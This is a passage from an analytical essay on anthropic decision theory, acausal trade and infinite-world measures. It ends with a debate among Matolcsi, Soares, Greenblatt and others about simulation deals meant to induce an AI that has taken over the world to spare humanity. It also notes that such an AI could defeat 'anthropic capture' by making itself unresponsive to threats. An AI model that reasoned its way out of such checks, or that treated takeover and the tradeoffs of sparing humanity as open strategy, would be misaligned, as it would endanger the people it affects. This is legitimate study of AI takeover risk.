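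He also asks how the agents could share a common prior, since they have no common history to base one on. A prior that gives a set of values more probability also gives it more weight in the joint utility function, so each agent has reason to prefer a prior that favors her own values. Another difficulty is that some conceivable agents are logically impossible. An agent who wanted to exclude them from the deal would have to work out which ones they are, and it is unclear how much effort she should put into this.

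Armstrong allows some exceptions. The deal could become profitable if a large network of agents had committed to and enforced it. It could also be worthwhile if the worlds where you don't exist are real and you care about what happens in them, but he regards this as ordinary acausal trade. ECL usually falls under this second exception, because in a large enough universe the agents with other values do exist.

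Neither exception applies to the earlier example of ten civilizations that were either all of type A or all of type B. The deal looked good beforehand, but whichever type exists can only lose by it. Read literally, the definition of ADT seems to recommend cooperating, since it uses prior probabilities and both types would gain by the linking. But Armstrong's objection to pre-existence deals implies that the civilizations should refuse. His second principle doesn't settle the matter. It lets us imagine an earlier Beauty who shares her copies' goals, but an imagined ancestor of both A and B would have to be impartial between their values, and neither type is.

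### Where the anthropic question reappears

ADT removes the need to choose between SIA and SSA, but its results still depend on the prior. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* describes anthropic updates as bets on possible worlds. An agent decides which worlds to bet on based on both how probable they are and how much her choice matters in them. In the example with a lonely world and a crowded one, whether someone with total values should cooperate depends on her prior for the crowded world. If physics doesn't determine that prior, two updateless agents can still disagree. ADT allows one of them to start with a prior that favors populous worlds in proportion to their populations, and she would then behave exactly as if she had combined SIA with EDT.

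The results also depend on how much evidence the agent sets aside. Civilizations of type A accept the bargain with type B if they choose as though they did not know their type. If they start from that knowledge, they refuse under SIA with EDT but still accept under narrow-class SSA with EDT. An agent who keeps any of her evidence therefore needs an anthropic framework to handle it.

As Oesterheld points out, an updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because her policy can specify a different act for each possible observation. In the calculator example, where the display is right 99% of the time, she can plan to bet on the statement only if the display shows that it is true. Suppose the bet wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $50 if it is false. Averaged over all the copies who use a calculator, this policy is worth half of ($0.99 − $0.50), or about +$0.25. But if she averages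 only over the copies who see "true", it is worth half of ($1 − $50), or −$24.50, the same as under narrow-class SSA. So she can learn from a calculator or a telescope, in the sense that matters for her decisions, if she uses total values or an average over everyone, but not if she uses the narrower average.

The agent still has to choose between total and average values, and that choice is why Cook's two ADT rows differed so widely on whether to act as though we are alone. But this is a question about ethics, and she may have views on it even if she has none about her chance of existing. If she is unsure whether to care about totals or averages, ADT doesn't help her decide.

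### What an evidential reasoner would commit to

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that followers of EDT who could modify themselves would become slightly different from updateless agents. He assumes that agents can't observe or predict one another's choices, and that their decisions correlate only because they may be using similar algorithms.

In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor then decides whether to pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each build a machine that always keeps its money, or an updateless machine that judges acts by its builder's prior. Two updateless machines would almost certainly choose alike. Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob will build one, so hers would value paying at about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and would therefore pay. But Alice believes that her choice of machine is no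 evidence about what Bob's machine will do. From her point of view the payment only loses $1, so she builds the machine that keeps its money.

Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successors to benefit the agents it was correlated with when it made the commitment, and not to act on any new correlations of their own. As in DiGiovanni's account, an agent judges the commitment by its beliefs when it makes the commitment, so a type A civilization that uses SIA with EDT would still commit to refusing the bargain.

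Such agents would still pay for some evidence about correlations. Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, but they don't know whether one agent's paying raises the other's chance of paying by 50 percentage points or by 10. Paying gains $0.50 on average in the first case and loses $0.70 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, always paying loses $0.10 on average. Finding out first and paying only in the good case gains $0.25 on average before the cost of the evidence, so both should investigate if the evidence costs less than that.

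The results are stranger if influence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Carol's, and Carol's influences Alice's, each with 50% probability. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, as in the similar circle earlier, and this is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. For 10 cents she can find out whether one of the three links is real. If she checks whether she influences Bob and pays only if she does, her plan is worth only $0.15, because Bob will probably make his own payment conditional in the same way. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, and pays only if so, the plan is worth $0.90, because Bob will then check whether Alice influences him and pay her in exactly the cases where she does.

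Finnveden finds it surprising that Alice should investigate who can influence her rather than whom she can influence. He is fairly confident of the result only under his assumption that nobody predicts anyone else. Alice must also avoid treating her own decision as evidence about Carol's influence. Once she knows what she chose, nothing Carol does can make that choice more or less likely, so Carol's influence seems to disappear. Other evidence can raise or lower Alice's estimate of the influence but leaves its expected value unchanged, provided that the evidence isn't an effect of her choice.

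Some knowledge is harmful even if it doesn't affect correlations. If Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, both may benefit from agreeing that whoever gains it will help the other. Once they know who has it, that person has no reason to agree. Learning one's type had the same effect on civilizations A and B. Finnveden compares these agents to traders who don't yet know how much they will value the goods on offer. Finding out who wants each good most helps allocate the goods, but it also makes some traders richer and others poorer, which is at best neutral for a trader who doesn't know which she will be. He tentatively suggests that the agents might do best to fix everyone's bargaining power before investigating, which resembles Oesterheld's case for updateless weights.

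The anthropic framework can also affect bargaining power. Finnveden notes that agents who think Alice is likely to exist will care more about what she does, so she has more reason to serve their values. Two civilizations that disagree about which kinds of agent are common will therefore value each other's help differently.

### Choosing as if one did not know

Someone who already knows her situation may see no reason to choose as if she did not. In his posts on acausal trade, Armstrong imagines a counterfactual mugging in which the outcome depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323, rather than on a coin flip. It could be worth committing to pay during the moment when you are unsure of the product, but it would be better just to do the multiplication. Like DiGiovanni, Armstrong thinks that an agent should commit in advance to paying, but has no reason to pay if she first hears of the game after she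 has lost.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the updateless reply as a generalized form of precommitment. Suppose a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100, but makes the threat only if it expects you to pay. If you can bind yourself beforehand not to pay, you should, because the predictor will then leave you alone. Since you can't foresee every such case, you might commit now to act in each one as you would have wanted to commit beforehand. Once you have made this general commitment, you need no further reason to follow it in a particular case. But you have to make the commitment at some time, and you have no reason to include games you already know you have lost.

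For bargaining, the objection is strongest when the only beneficiaries are agents who might have existed. This is true for the ten civilizations that know they are all of type A, and Armstrong's reply to pre-existence deals fully applies to them.

The original bargain between A and B is different because both types exist in both worlds. A civilization that knows it is of type A can use SIA and still have a reason to cooperate, without disregarding anything it knows, as long as it counts its copies only once.

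## Infinite worlds and unequal weights on observers

An agent can count her copies, whether once or twice, only if there are finitely many of them. Oesterheld's calculations, like all the others so far, assume finitely many agents. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many civilizations of each type, A and B.

### Why counting fails

SIA weights worlds by the number of observers like oneself, so a world with infinitely many outweighs any world with finitely many, however unlikely the infinite world seemed beforehand. In *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, Gunter (2019) accepts that a believer in SIA should normally be certain that the universe is infinite. Gunter avoids this conclusion by using surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, but this requires a prior that makes infinite worlds infinitely improbable.

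For a bargainer, this certainty would remove the worry that she has no partners. But she can't use SIA to work out which infinite world she is in. Suppose civilizations like ours orbit one star in a million in one world and one in a trillion in another. Both worlds contain infinitely many such civilizations, so SIA multiplies both priors by infinity. To use wide-class SSA, she needs the share of observers who are like her, which is infinity divided by infinity. Narrow-class SSA still gives an answer, but it leaves the odds between the two worlds unchanged. If she follows EDT, she also has to add up payoffs over infinitely many copies.

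Even the share of each type within a single world can depend on the order of counting. For example, a line of civilizations could have a beginning but no end and alternate between types A and B. Counting them in order gives half As. Another order takes the first two As, then the first B, then the next two As, then the next B, and so on. This also counts every civilization exactly once, but gives two thirds As. Counting nine As for each B gives 90% As.

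This matters for the earlier bargain, in which each civilization gives up 1 unit to provide 3 to the other type. If half the civilizations are Bs, type A gains 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit per civilization from universal cooperation. If a tenth are Bs, type A loses 0.6 units per civilization (3 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.6). Type A therefore seems to have reason both to accept and to refuse the bargain in the same universe.

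Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, show that anyone who thought no order was better than any other would have to be certain that the number of observers is finite. They take this as a decisive reason to reject that view. They think a simple order deserves more trust than a contrived one. The two-to-one count above is contrived because the gap between the positions it has reached among the As and the Bs keeps growing. After 3,000 civilizations, it has reached As at about position 4,000 but Bs only at position 2,000.

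### Density in place of number

The natural fix is to count civilizations within a sphere and let the sphere grow. If the share of type A inside it approaches a limit, that limit is the share of type A in the universe. The choice of centre doesn't affect the limit as long as there is an upper bound on how densely civilizations can be packed. Two spheres with a radius of 1,000 and centres 1 unit apart overlap in more than 99.9% of their volume, and that percentage rises as they grow.

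This may be all a bargainer needs, because Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile compromise uses only the probabilities p(t′|t), since the number of players cancels when there are many. So the results of the earlier example, where one type outnumbered the other by ten to one, would be the same if both worlds were infinite. A follower of EDT would still refuse the bargain under wide-class SSA and accept it under narrow-class SSA.

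SIA can use density too, by weighting each world by the number of observers like oneself per unit of volume. The world with civilizations around one star in a million then gets a million times the weight of the one with civilizations around one star in a trillion, if their stars are equally dense. But this changes SIA. A larger universe no longer gets more weight than a smaller one of the same density, so SIA is no longer certain that the universe is infinite. (It still rules out an infinite space with finitely many civilizations, where the density is zero.)

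This change can reverse a decision. In the example with a lonely world and a crowded one, SIA favoured the crowded world by 1,000 to 1, which made cooperating worthwhile even for someone with average values. If the crowded world is also 1,000 times as large, the density of civilizations like ours is the same in both. SIA then gives the same result as narrow-class SSA, and someone with average values should refuse to cooperate.

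Densities in different universes are also hard to compare. Gunter imagines two universes that are identical except that every physical structure is half as large in one of them. In three dimensions, the universe with the smaller structures has eight times the density of observers, but this seems a poor reason to expect to live there. Gunter suggests measuring a region by how much information it can hold, which would make the two densities equal. This works if space consists of cells with finitely many states, but not yet if space is continuous, because the exact position of even one particle can take infinitely many bits to write down. Wide-class SSA avoids the difficulty because changing the unit of volume multiplies the density of observers like oneself and the density of all observers by the same factor.

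### Worlds with no natural order

The limit may not exist. Adapting another of Gunter's examples, suppose that types A and B occupy alternate rings around a central point, and that each ring has the same area as everything inside it. As the circle grows, type B's share keeps rising and falling, approaching 2/3 at the outer edge of each B ring and 1/3 at the outer edge of each A ring. If type A can give up 1 unit to provide 1.5, cooperating is worth about +0.67 per civilization when the share is 2/3 and −0.17 when it is 1/3. Gunter thinks our universe is very unlikely to have a structure like this.

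In other worlds, two reasonable methods give different limits. Dorr and Arntzenius describe an endless road with a wall across it. West of the wall there is a house every 100 metres, and east of it there is a house every 10 kilometres. If we extend the count by equal distances in both directions, 100 houses in every 101 are in the west. If we extend it by equal numbers of houses, half are in the west. They recommend averaging the simple methods, giving more weight to the simpler ones.

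Suppose that type A lives in the west and type B in the east, and that cooperating again provides 3 units for each unit given up. Type A should refuse to cooperate under the first method and cooperate under the second. If it gives the two methods equal weight, type B's share is about 25.5%, just above the 25% at which cooperating breaks even. So the decision may depend on how much simpler one method seems than the other.

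Modern cosmology makes the problem worse. Spheres don't help in relativistic spacetime, where the nearest equivalent regions usually contain infinitely many observers. Many versions of inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast before the hot Big Bang, also imply that this expansion always continues somewhere and that pockets of ordinary space never stop forming. To compare observers across these pockets, physicists choose a cutoff, count the observers before it, and see how the counts compare as they move the cutoff later. The question of which cutoff to choose is called the measure problem.

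One method, the proper-time measure, follows every path from an initial surface for the same length of time. New pockets form so quickly that nearly all the observers it counts live very soon after their own Big Bang, when space was far hotter than the 2.7 degrees above absolute zero that we measure. Following a single pocket into its cold future can produce the opposite problem. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains that such a pocket contains only a few normal observers but infinitely many Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in nearly empty space.

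Physicists disagree about how serious the measure problem is. According to *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026), different cutoffs lead to widely varying predictions. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) maintains that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, though the problem is milder in its model because every region ends in the same physical state. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, weight each possible universe as SIA does. They set the measure problem aside and expect their method to apply to infinite universes once someone has solved it.

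Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to reject infinite universes on these grounds. Physicists can discard a measure that makes our own observations wildly improbable and look for another simple one, which is roughly what they already do. This helps a bargainer less, because two measures might predict the same temperature for the sky but different numbers of civilizations that value art, and she can't observe those civilizations to find out which measure is right. For example, a measure that gives more weight to young pockets also gives more weight to the values of species that evolve quickly.

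### Weighting observers by simplicity

Infinitely many observers can't have equal weights that add up to one, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero are usually taken to add up to zero. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require equal weights anyway. It appeals to Bertrand's paradox, in which several equally natural ways of choosing at random give different probabilities. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine views that favour some observers over others. They find that such views help resist the conclusion that we are Boltzmann brains, but lead to puzzles about when to trust known chances and one's own future beliefs.

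The best-known proposal for unequal weights uses the universal distribution, which gives more weight to things that a short computer program can produce. In a chosen programming language, an observer gets a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks her out. Supporters usually assume that this program has two parts, one that generates the world from its laws and one that locates the observer in it. They call the approach UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, however many observers there are.

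Suppose a world contains 1,024 civilizations of type A and 1,024 of type B. Locating the group of As takes 100 bits, and locating the group of Bs takes 103. Picking out one member of either group takes another 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. The program for the world is the same for everyone, so we can ignore it. Each A then has a weight of 2^−110 and each B a weight of 2^−113. Type A gets 8/9 of the total weight, although the groups are the same size.

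Suppose a bargainer uses these weights for her partners' contributions as well as for her own identity. With a return of 3, cooperating is worth 3 × 1/9 − 8/9 = −0.56 to type A and 3 × 8/9 − 1/9 = +2.56 to type B, whereas equal weights would make it worth +1 to both. Type A therefore refuses the deal, although type B would welcome it. They could still agree on a compromise in which type A gives less. If they used the weights as the exponents in Treutlein's version of the Nash bargaining solution, the type that is easier to specify would count for more in that compromise too.

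The weights also depend on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another with a translator added, so the choice of language can change K by at most the translator's length, but even a short translator can change whether the types compromise. Suppose type B uses a language in which its own group takes 100 bits to locate and type A's takes 103, perhaps because its coordinates start from its own star. Each type now gives itself 8/9 of the weight, and both refuse. If they can adjust how much they give, and returns follow the square root of resources as in Treutlein's model, each expects to gain only 0.8% from the compromise, compared with 41% if both used equal weights. When scientists use the universal distribution to predict data, enough data will usually outweigh the choice of language, but two civilizations that never observe each other can't settle their disagreement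 this way.

The proposal is appealing because it gives definite weights in infinite worlds, and it could explain why we needn't worry about Boltzmann brains, if locating one in an endless future takes a very long program. It also extends a familiar preference for simple theories to theories about who one is. But it is much less appealing in small cases. If identical people wake up in rooms numbered from one to a million, few of us would expect to be in room 1 just because its number is short. Some supporters take the weights to measure how much they care about each person, rather than how likely they are to be that person. On that view, it seems unfair to care less about someone's suffering because her location takes longer to describe.

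The implications of the universal distribution are also hard to work out. If type B grew to about a million civilizations, picking out one of them would take 20 bits instead of 10, so the group's total weight would not change with its size, much as under SSA. But if the shortest programs instead specify positions in space, and each position takes the same number of bits, a larger group gets more weight, as under SIA. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so a bargainer may have to guess which of these is closer to the truth. She could therefore remain as unsure about her partners as she was before, even though the rule is mathematically exact.

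### What a gain is worth in an infinite world

Infinity affects values as well as probabilities. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain 1 unit by refusing or 2 by cooperating, ordinary addition gives an infinite total either way, so she has no reason to prefer cooperating. Defenders of ECL reply that everyone faces this problem, because an infinite universe probably already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and even saving a life doesn't change the totals. Oesterheld acknowledges severe complications, but he expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions drawn from finite cases.

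Several proposed solutions support cooperation in simple examples. One compares two acts within a growing region and ranks one act above the other if it does better in every region beyond a certain size. If As and Bs alternate and the return is 3, cooperating does better by about 1 unit per civilization in the region. Another allows infinite totals to differ in size, so twice an infinite gain is more than the gain itself. A third discounts distant locations enough to keep the total finite, and the universal distribution can provide the discount.

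The reply only partly succeeds, because ECL depends more than ordinary altruism does on the order in which we add up differences in value. Saving one life changes a finite part of the universe, so in any order the total eventually reaches +1 and stays there. An agent who practises ECL counts differences in infinitely many places, and the order can determine whether they add up to a gain or a loss, as it did for types A and B.

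Oesterheld describes superrationality as a case of what Bostrom calls class action, in which an agent's choice is correlated with infinitely many others. He isn't sure whether this makes infinite ethics harder or helps to solve it. It could help someone who cares about the average across an infinite universe, because a choice correlated with a fixed fraction of all civilizations can change that average, while her act alone cannot.

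One approach to infinite ethics would undermine ECL completely. Under what Bostrom calls the causal approach, an agent evaluates an act only by the changes it causes and ignores the value of the rest of the universe. This lets her say that saving a life is good, but it also excludes every benefit of correlated choices, as CDT does.

The evidentialist's wager also becomes more extreme, because the credence in EDT it requires shrinks as the number of civilizations grows. In an infinite universe, any positive credence would be enough. Someone who already distrusted the wager is unlikely to find this version more convincing.

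## Deals that work by simulating the other party

Some acausal deals change the number of observers, because one party runs simulations of another's situation and rewards the simulated versions if they do what it wants. Anyone in that situation then has to consider that she may be a simulation. If she is, complying helps cause the reward, so even someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can have a reason to comply.

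### What the offer is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone runs 99 simulations of an agent's situation, and that nobody inside them can tell they are simulated. The unsimulated agent loses 1 by complying, while the simulated versions lose nothing. If all the simulated versions comply, the simulators make a single payment of 1 in the outside world.

Under SIA, the world with simulations gets a weight of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the world without them gets 0.9. The agent's credence that she is a simulation is therefore 9.9/10.9, or about 91%. Under narrow-class SSA the two worlds keep their prior probabilities, so it is 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%. (Under wide-class SSA, it depends on who else exists, inside the simulations and outside them.)

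A follower of CDT who uses SIA and expects the other versions to comply assigns a probability of 0.908 to being a simulation. If she is one, complying secures the payment of 1, and if she isn't, she loses 1 by complying. Complying is therefore worth 0.908 − 0.092, or about +0.82. An updateless agent who cares only about the unsimulated world compares policies instead. A policy of complying loses 1 for certain and has a 10% chance of gaining 1, so it is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, however many simulations there are.

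The number of simulations affects only the first agent because each of the 99 simulated versions takes credit for the whole payment. Each is right that the payment depends on her if the other 98 comply, but together they count a payment of 1 as 99. If each counts only her share, complying is worth 0.908/99 − 0.092, or about −0.083. This is the updateless agent's −0.9 divided by 10.9, the expected number of agents in her situation. So SIA leads her to comply only if she also takes credit for the whole payment.

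Even then she might refuse, because if she expects the other versions to refuse, complying can't bring about the payment and refusing is better. CDT can therefore leave her stuck with refusing, a bad policy like the inferior plans that Tewolde and colleagues found in games where players forget.

The table shows how large the single payment must be to make complying worthwhile. The CDT rows apply if she expects the other versions to comply.

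| Reasoner | 9 simulations | 99 simulations | 999 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| EDT with SIA | 1.90 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| CDT with narrow-class SSA | 10.1 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| EDT with narrow-class SSA, or updateless | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An EDT agent who uses SIA becomes almost certain that the simulators exist as the number of simulations grows. But she weighs one payment against one loss, so she never complies for a payment of 1 or less. If the simulators instead paid 1 for each simulated version, the updateless agent would value complying at 0.1 × 99 − 1 = +8.9, the same as for a single payment of 99.

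The anthropic frameworks disagree here only because it is uncertain whether any simulations exist. Suppose the universe is known to contain very many regions, each with one unsimulated agent, and that in a tenth of them someone runs 99 simulations. Simulated agents then outnumber unsimulated ones by 9.9 to 1, and an agent's credence that she is simulated is 91% under all three frameworks. Her choice therefore depends on her decision theory and not on her anthropic framework. A follower of CDT who expects the others to comply still values complying at +0.82, while a follower of EDT refuses, because complying loses 1 per region and gains 0.1.

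### Running simulations to affect one's own chances

Oesterheld discusses two proposals by Paul Almond, who applied EDT to civilizations that might run simulations. If a civilization would dislike being in a simulation, it can decide not to create any, which is evidence that similar civilizations do the same. Or it can create many simulations and treat the inhabitants well, perhaps giving them an afterlife, which would be evidence that it is itself in a simulation whose creators treat it well. Almond suggested that a civilization without the necessary computers could set up a legal or corporate body to run the simulations later. The reasoning resembles that of the lottery player who planned to copy itself if it won.

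Oesterheld points out that a decision about whether to run simulations may hardly change the probability of being in one if simulations require few resources. Suppose each civilization that runs simulations runs 1,000 of them. If a tenth of unsimulated civilizations do so, 99.0% of all civilizations are simulated, and if a fifth do so, 99.5% are. With one simulation each, the figures would be 9% and 17%. But if a decision to be kind raises the proportion of kind simulators from a tenth to a fifth, it doubles a simulated civilization's chance of kind treatment, however many simulations there are.

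Oesterheld thinks these ideas are relevant mainly to agents who care about copies of themselves. He adds that under ADT, an agent's decision can affect what fraction of its copies are in a given simulation.

### Would simulators want to trade?

Traders can also use simulations to learn about potential trading partners. Tom Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, argues that a trader would want to simulate our period of history because it comes shortly before civilization can make binding deals. The simulation would show who ends up in power once there is highly capable AI, what they value and whether they want to trade. Davidson expects anyone who simulates us for other reasons, such as entertainment or social science, to sell what they learn to neighbours who want to trade, so those traders would run fewer simulations of their own.

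This makes trade a likely use of a simulation, but doesn't make it likely that we are in a simulation. One reply to Davidson is that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another is that entertainers might rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, from which a trader would learn little about how such events usually turn out. Simulations that are run late in a universe's history might come after everyone has settled their deals, or when too few resources remain for trade to matter.

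A more basic reply is that nobody has a decision theory reliable enough to show that acausal trade happens at all. Davidson answers that we can be confident without a complete theory, just as we can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He thinks EDT and updateless choice both seem to support acausal trade, and that even CDT allows trade based on simulations. The critic is unpersuaded and argues that philosophers are bad at surveying the possible theories, since nobody thought updatelessness worth investigating for the first half century of decision theory.

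The same critic raises a free-rider problem. There are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders must simulate a sample and rely on statistics for the rest. A civilization could then benefit from others' generosity without contributing, and if many did so, trade might collapse. Davidson replies that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is simulated about a million times. Each could limit its rewards to those it sees rewarding the civilizations they simulate. He thinks this arrangement would be stable once established, but leaves open whether civilizations could reach it.

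### Paying an AI to spare humanity

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a simulation deal with an AI that has taken over the world and doesn't share human values. He traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on a message board in 2007. Nelson's version became known as AI deterrence, and the idea later appeared in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". An AI might defeat this kind of threat if, before looking at the outside world, it made itself unable to respond to threats. Anyone who then simulated it would find that threats didn't work.

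Matolcsi proposes rewards instead. In his scenario, humanity keeps control of its AI in some worlds and settles much of the universe. Its descendants then simulate many societies in which an AI takes over. If a simulated AI leaves its humans in peace, and commits to this before investigating whether it is in a simulation, the descendants give it ten real planets. By sparing Earth, a paperclip-maximizing AI would lose one planet if it is not in a simulation and gain ten if it is. Humanity thus gives up planets in the worlds where it keeps control in exchange for being spared in worlds where it loses control. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad bargain for someone with total values, but he thinks many people would give up distant planets to save their families.

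Nate Soares, who had argued in an earlier essay that decision theory won't save us from such an AI, replied in the comments that the number of simulations makes no difference. If humanity keeps control in 1/X of reality and spends 1/Y of its universe there on the AI's goals, the offer is worth 1/(XY) of a universe. An AI that cares about the outside world should accept if this is more than it would give up by sparing Earth. This is the updateless calculation from the example, where a 10% chance of simulators meant they had to give the AI ten times what it gave up.

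An AI that cared about the experiences of its own copies would respond to the number of simulations. Soares thinks it would regard the offer as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi denies that the offer is a threat, because even a simulated AI that refuses would get a computer to live on, and he wants every such AI to end up glad that it exists. A later variant, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, also avoids harsh punishment. In this proposal, strong agents treat weak ones well in case beings outside any mathematics or logic they know are testing them, and most agents who believe they are about to decide the fate of the universe may be in such a test. Kind agents might get a googolplex times more paperclips, while the testers would only spend a little less on the wishes of harsh ones.

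Ryan Greenblatt mostly agrees with Matolcsi, but adds that nobody has to simulate an AI that doesn't follow CDT, as long as they can predict what it will do. Matolcsi accepts that, for an ideal reasoner, a million simulations offering ten planets each are no better than one offering ten million. He would still run the million, because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully, and dividing the reward takes almost no extra resources. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that such plans assume an AI will share our confusion about anthropics.

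### Rival simulations and shorter descriptions

Lucius Bushnaq points out that in the worlds where the AI wins, it could also simulate its younger self, without rewarding mercy. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it won. The AI would then need to run about 100,000 simulations of its own for its younger self to be roughly 90% confident that it isn't in one of humanity's.

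However, rival simulators have to reward refusal to change the agent's decision, because lowering that confidence isn't enough. In the worked example, suppose the 90% world also contains 99 simulations, in which complying brings neither reward nor loss. Under SIA, the agent's credence that she is in a rewarded simulation falls from 91% to 9.9%, but her credence that she is unsimulated also falls, from 9.2% to 1%. Complying is therefore still worth about +0.09 under CDT.

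Matolcsi also says that the rewards take more resources than the simulations. He doubts that an AI would offer larger rewards than people who value Earth far more than other planets. In the example, though, a single reward of about 0.1 for refusing would be enough, because the rivals' world is nine times as probable.

The commenter dxu argues that a simulated AI should get less weight than an unsimulated one under the universal distribution, because a program that locates it must first locate the civilization that runs the simulation. Matolcsi thinks the two descriptions are equally long, since both must specify a planet. If locating each simulated agent in the worked example takes just four more bits than locating the unsimulated one, the 99 simulations have a combined weight of 0.1 × 99/16, or 0.62, against 1 for the unsimulated agent, so under CDT she should refuse.

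### Whether humanity could afford the price

If the number of simulations doesn't matter, the deal depends on how often humanity succeeds and how much it will offer. Soares discusses this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality. If success requires 75 quantum coin flips to all land the right way, it occurs in about one branch in 4 × 10^22. Even if the survivors offered everything they owned, they could hardly get one star for the people in branches where humanity fails.

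Matolcsi replies that the relevant branches needn't have separated from ours recently. Soares agrees that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, because different people would have been born. But survivors in more distant branches would have many more failed civilizations to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

Soares also doubted that the survivors could work out which AI to reward. Matolcsi answers with an example of two AIs, one real and one simulated, that want different things and can't tell which they are. Each can give up a planet, and the simulated one will receive ten if it does. If each AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of giving up the planet is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = +4.5 planets, even though the simulators never modelled the real AI. After a private discussion, Soares conceded that the simulators don't need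 an exact match for the real AI. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to selling humanity to whichever aliens make the best offer, and that those aliens might not treat us well.

The AI may also lose much more than one planet by sparing humanity, since doing so could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. Under assumptions Greenblatt calls conservative, evolved life controls 1% of reality and will give up a millionth of its resources to prevent such killings. Multiplying these fractions also gives a hundred-millionth, so the offer would only just make up for a one-year delay.

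The survivors must also be willing to hand over what they promised once they are safe. Wei Dai doubts that anyone today can bind them to do so, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books. Another commenter replies that an AI unsure whether they will keep the promise might put the chance at 50% and still accept the deal. By Soares's formula, halving that chance only doubles the amount they must promise.

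Greenblatt suggests that civilizations could treat the deal as insurance. Suppose three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the other planets' AIs in return for sparing their makers. People then die only if all three planets lose control, a 12.5% chance. Soares objects that competent civilizations will work out their own chances before joining, just as healthy people won't share an insurance pool with a smoker who already has a tumour. Greenblatt replies that they would all have wanted the agreement before doing that calculation. An updateless civilization would keep to it, but one that has already learned it is safe may see only a loss, like type A after learning its type.
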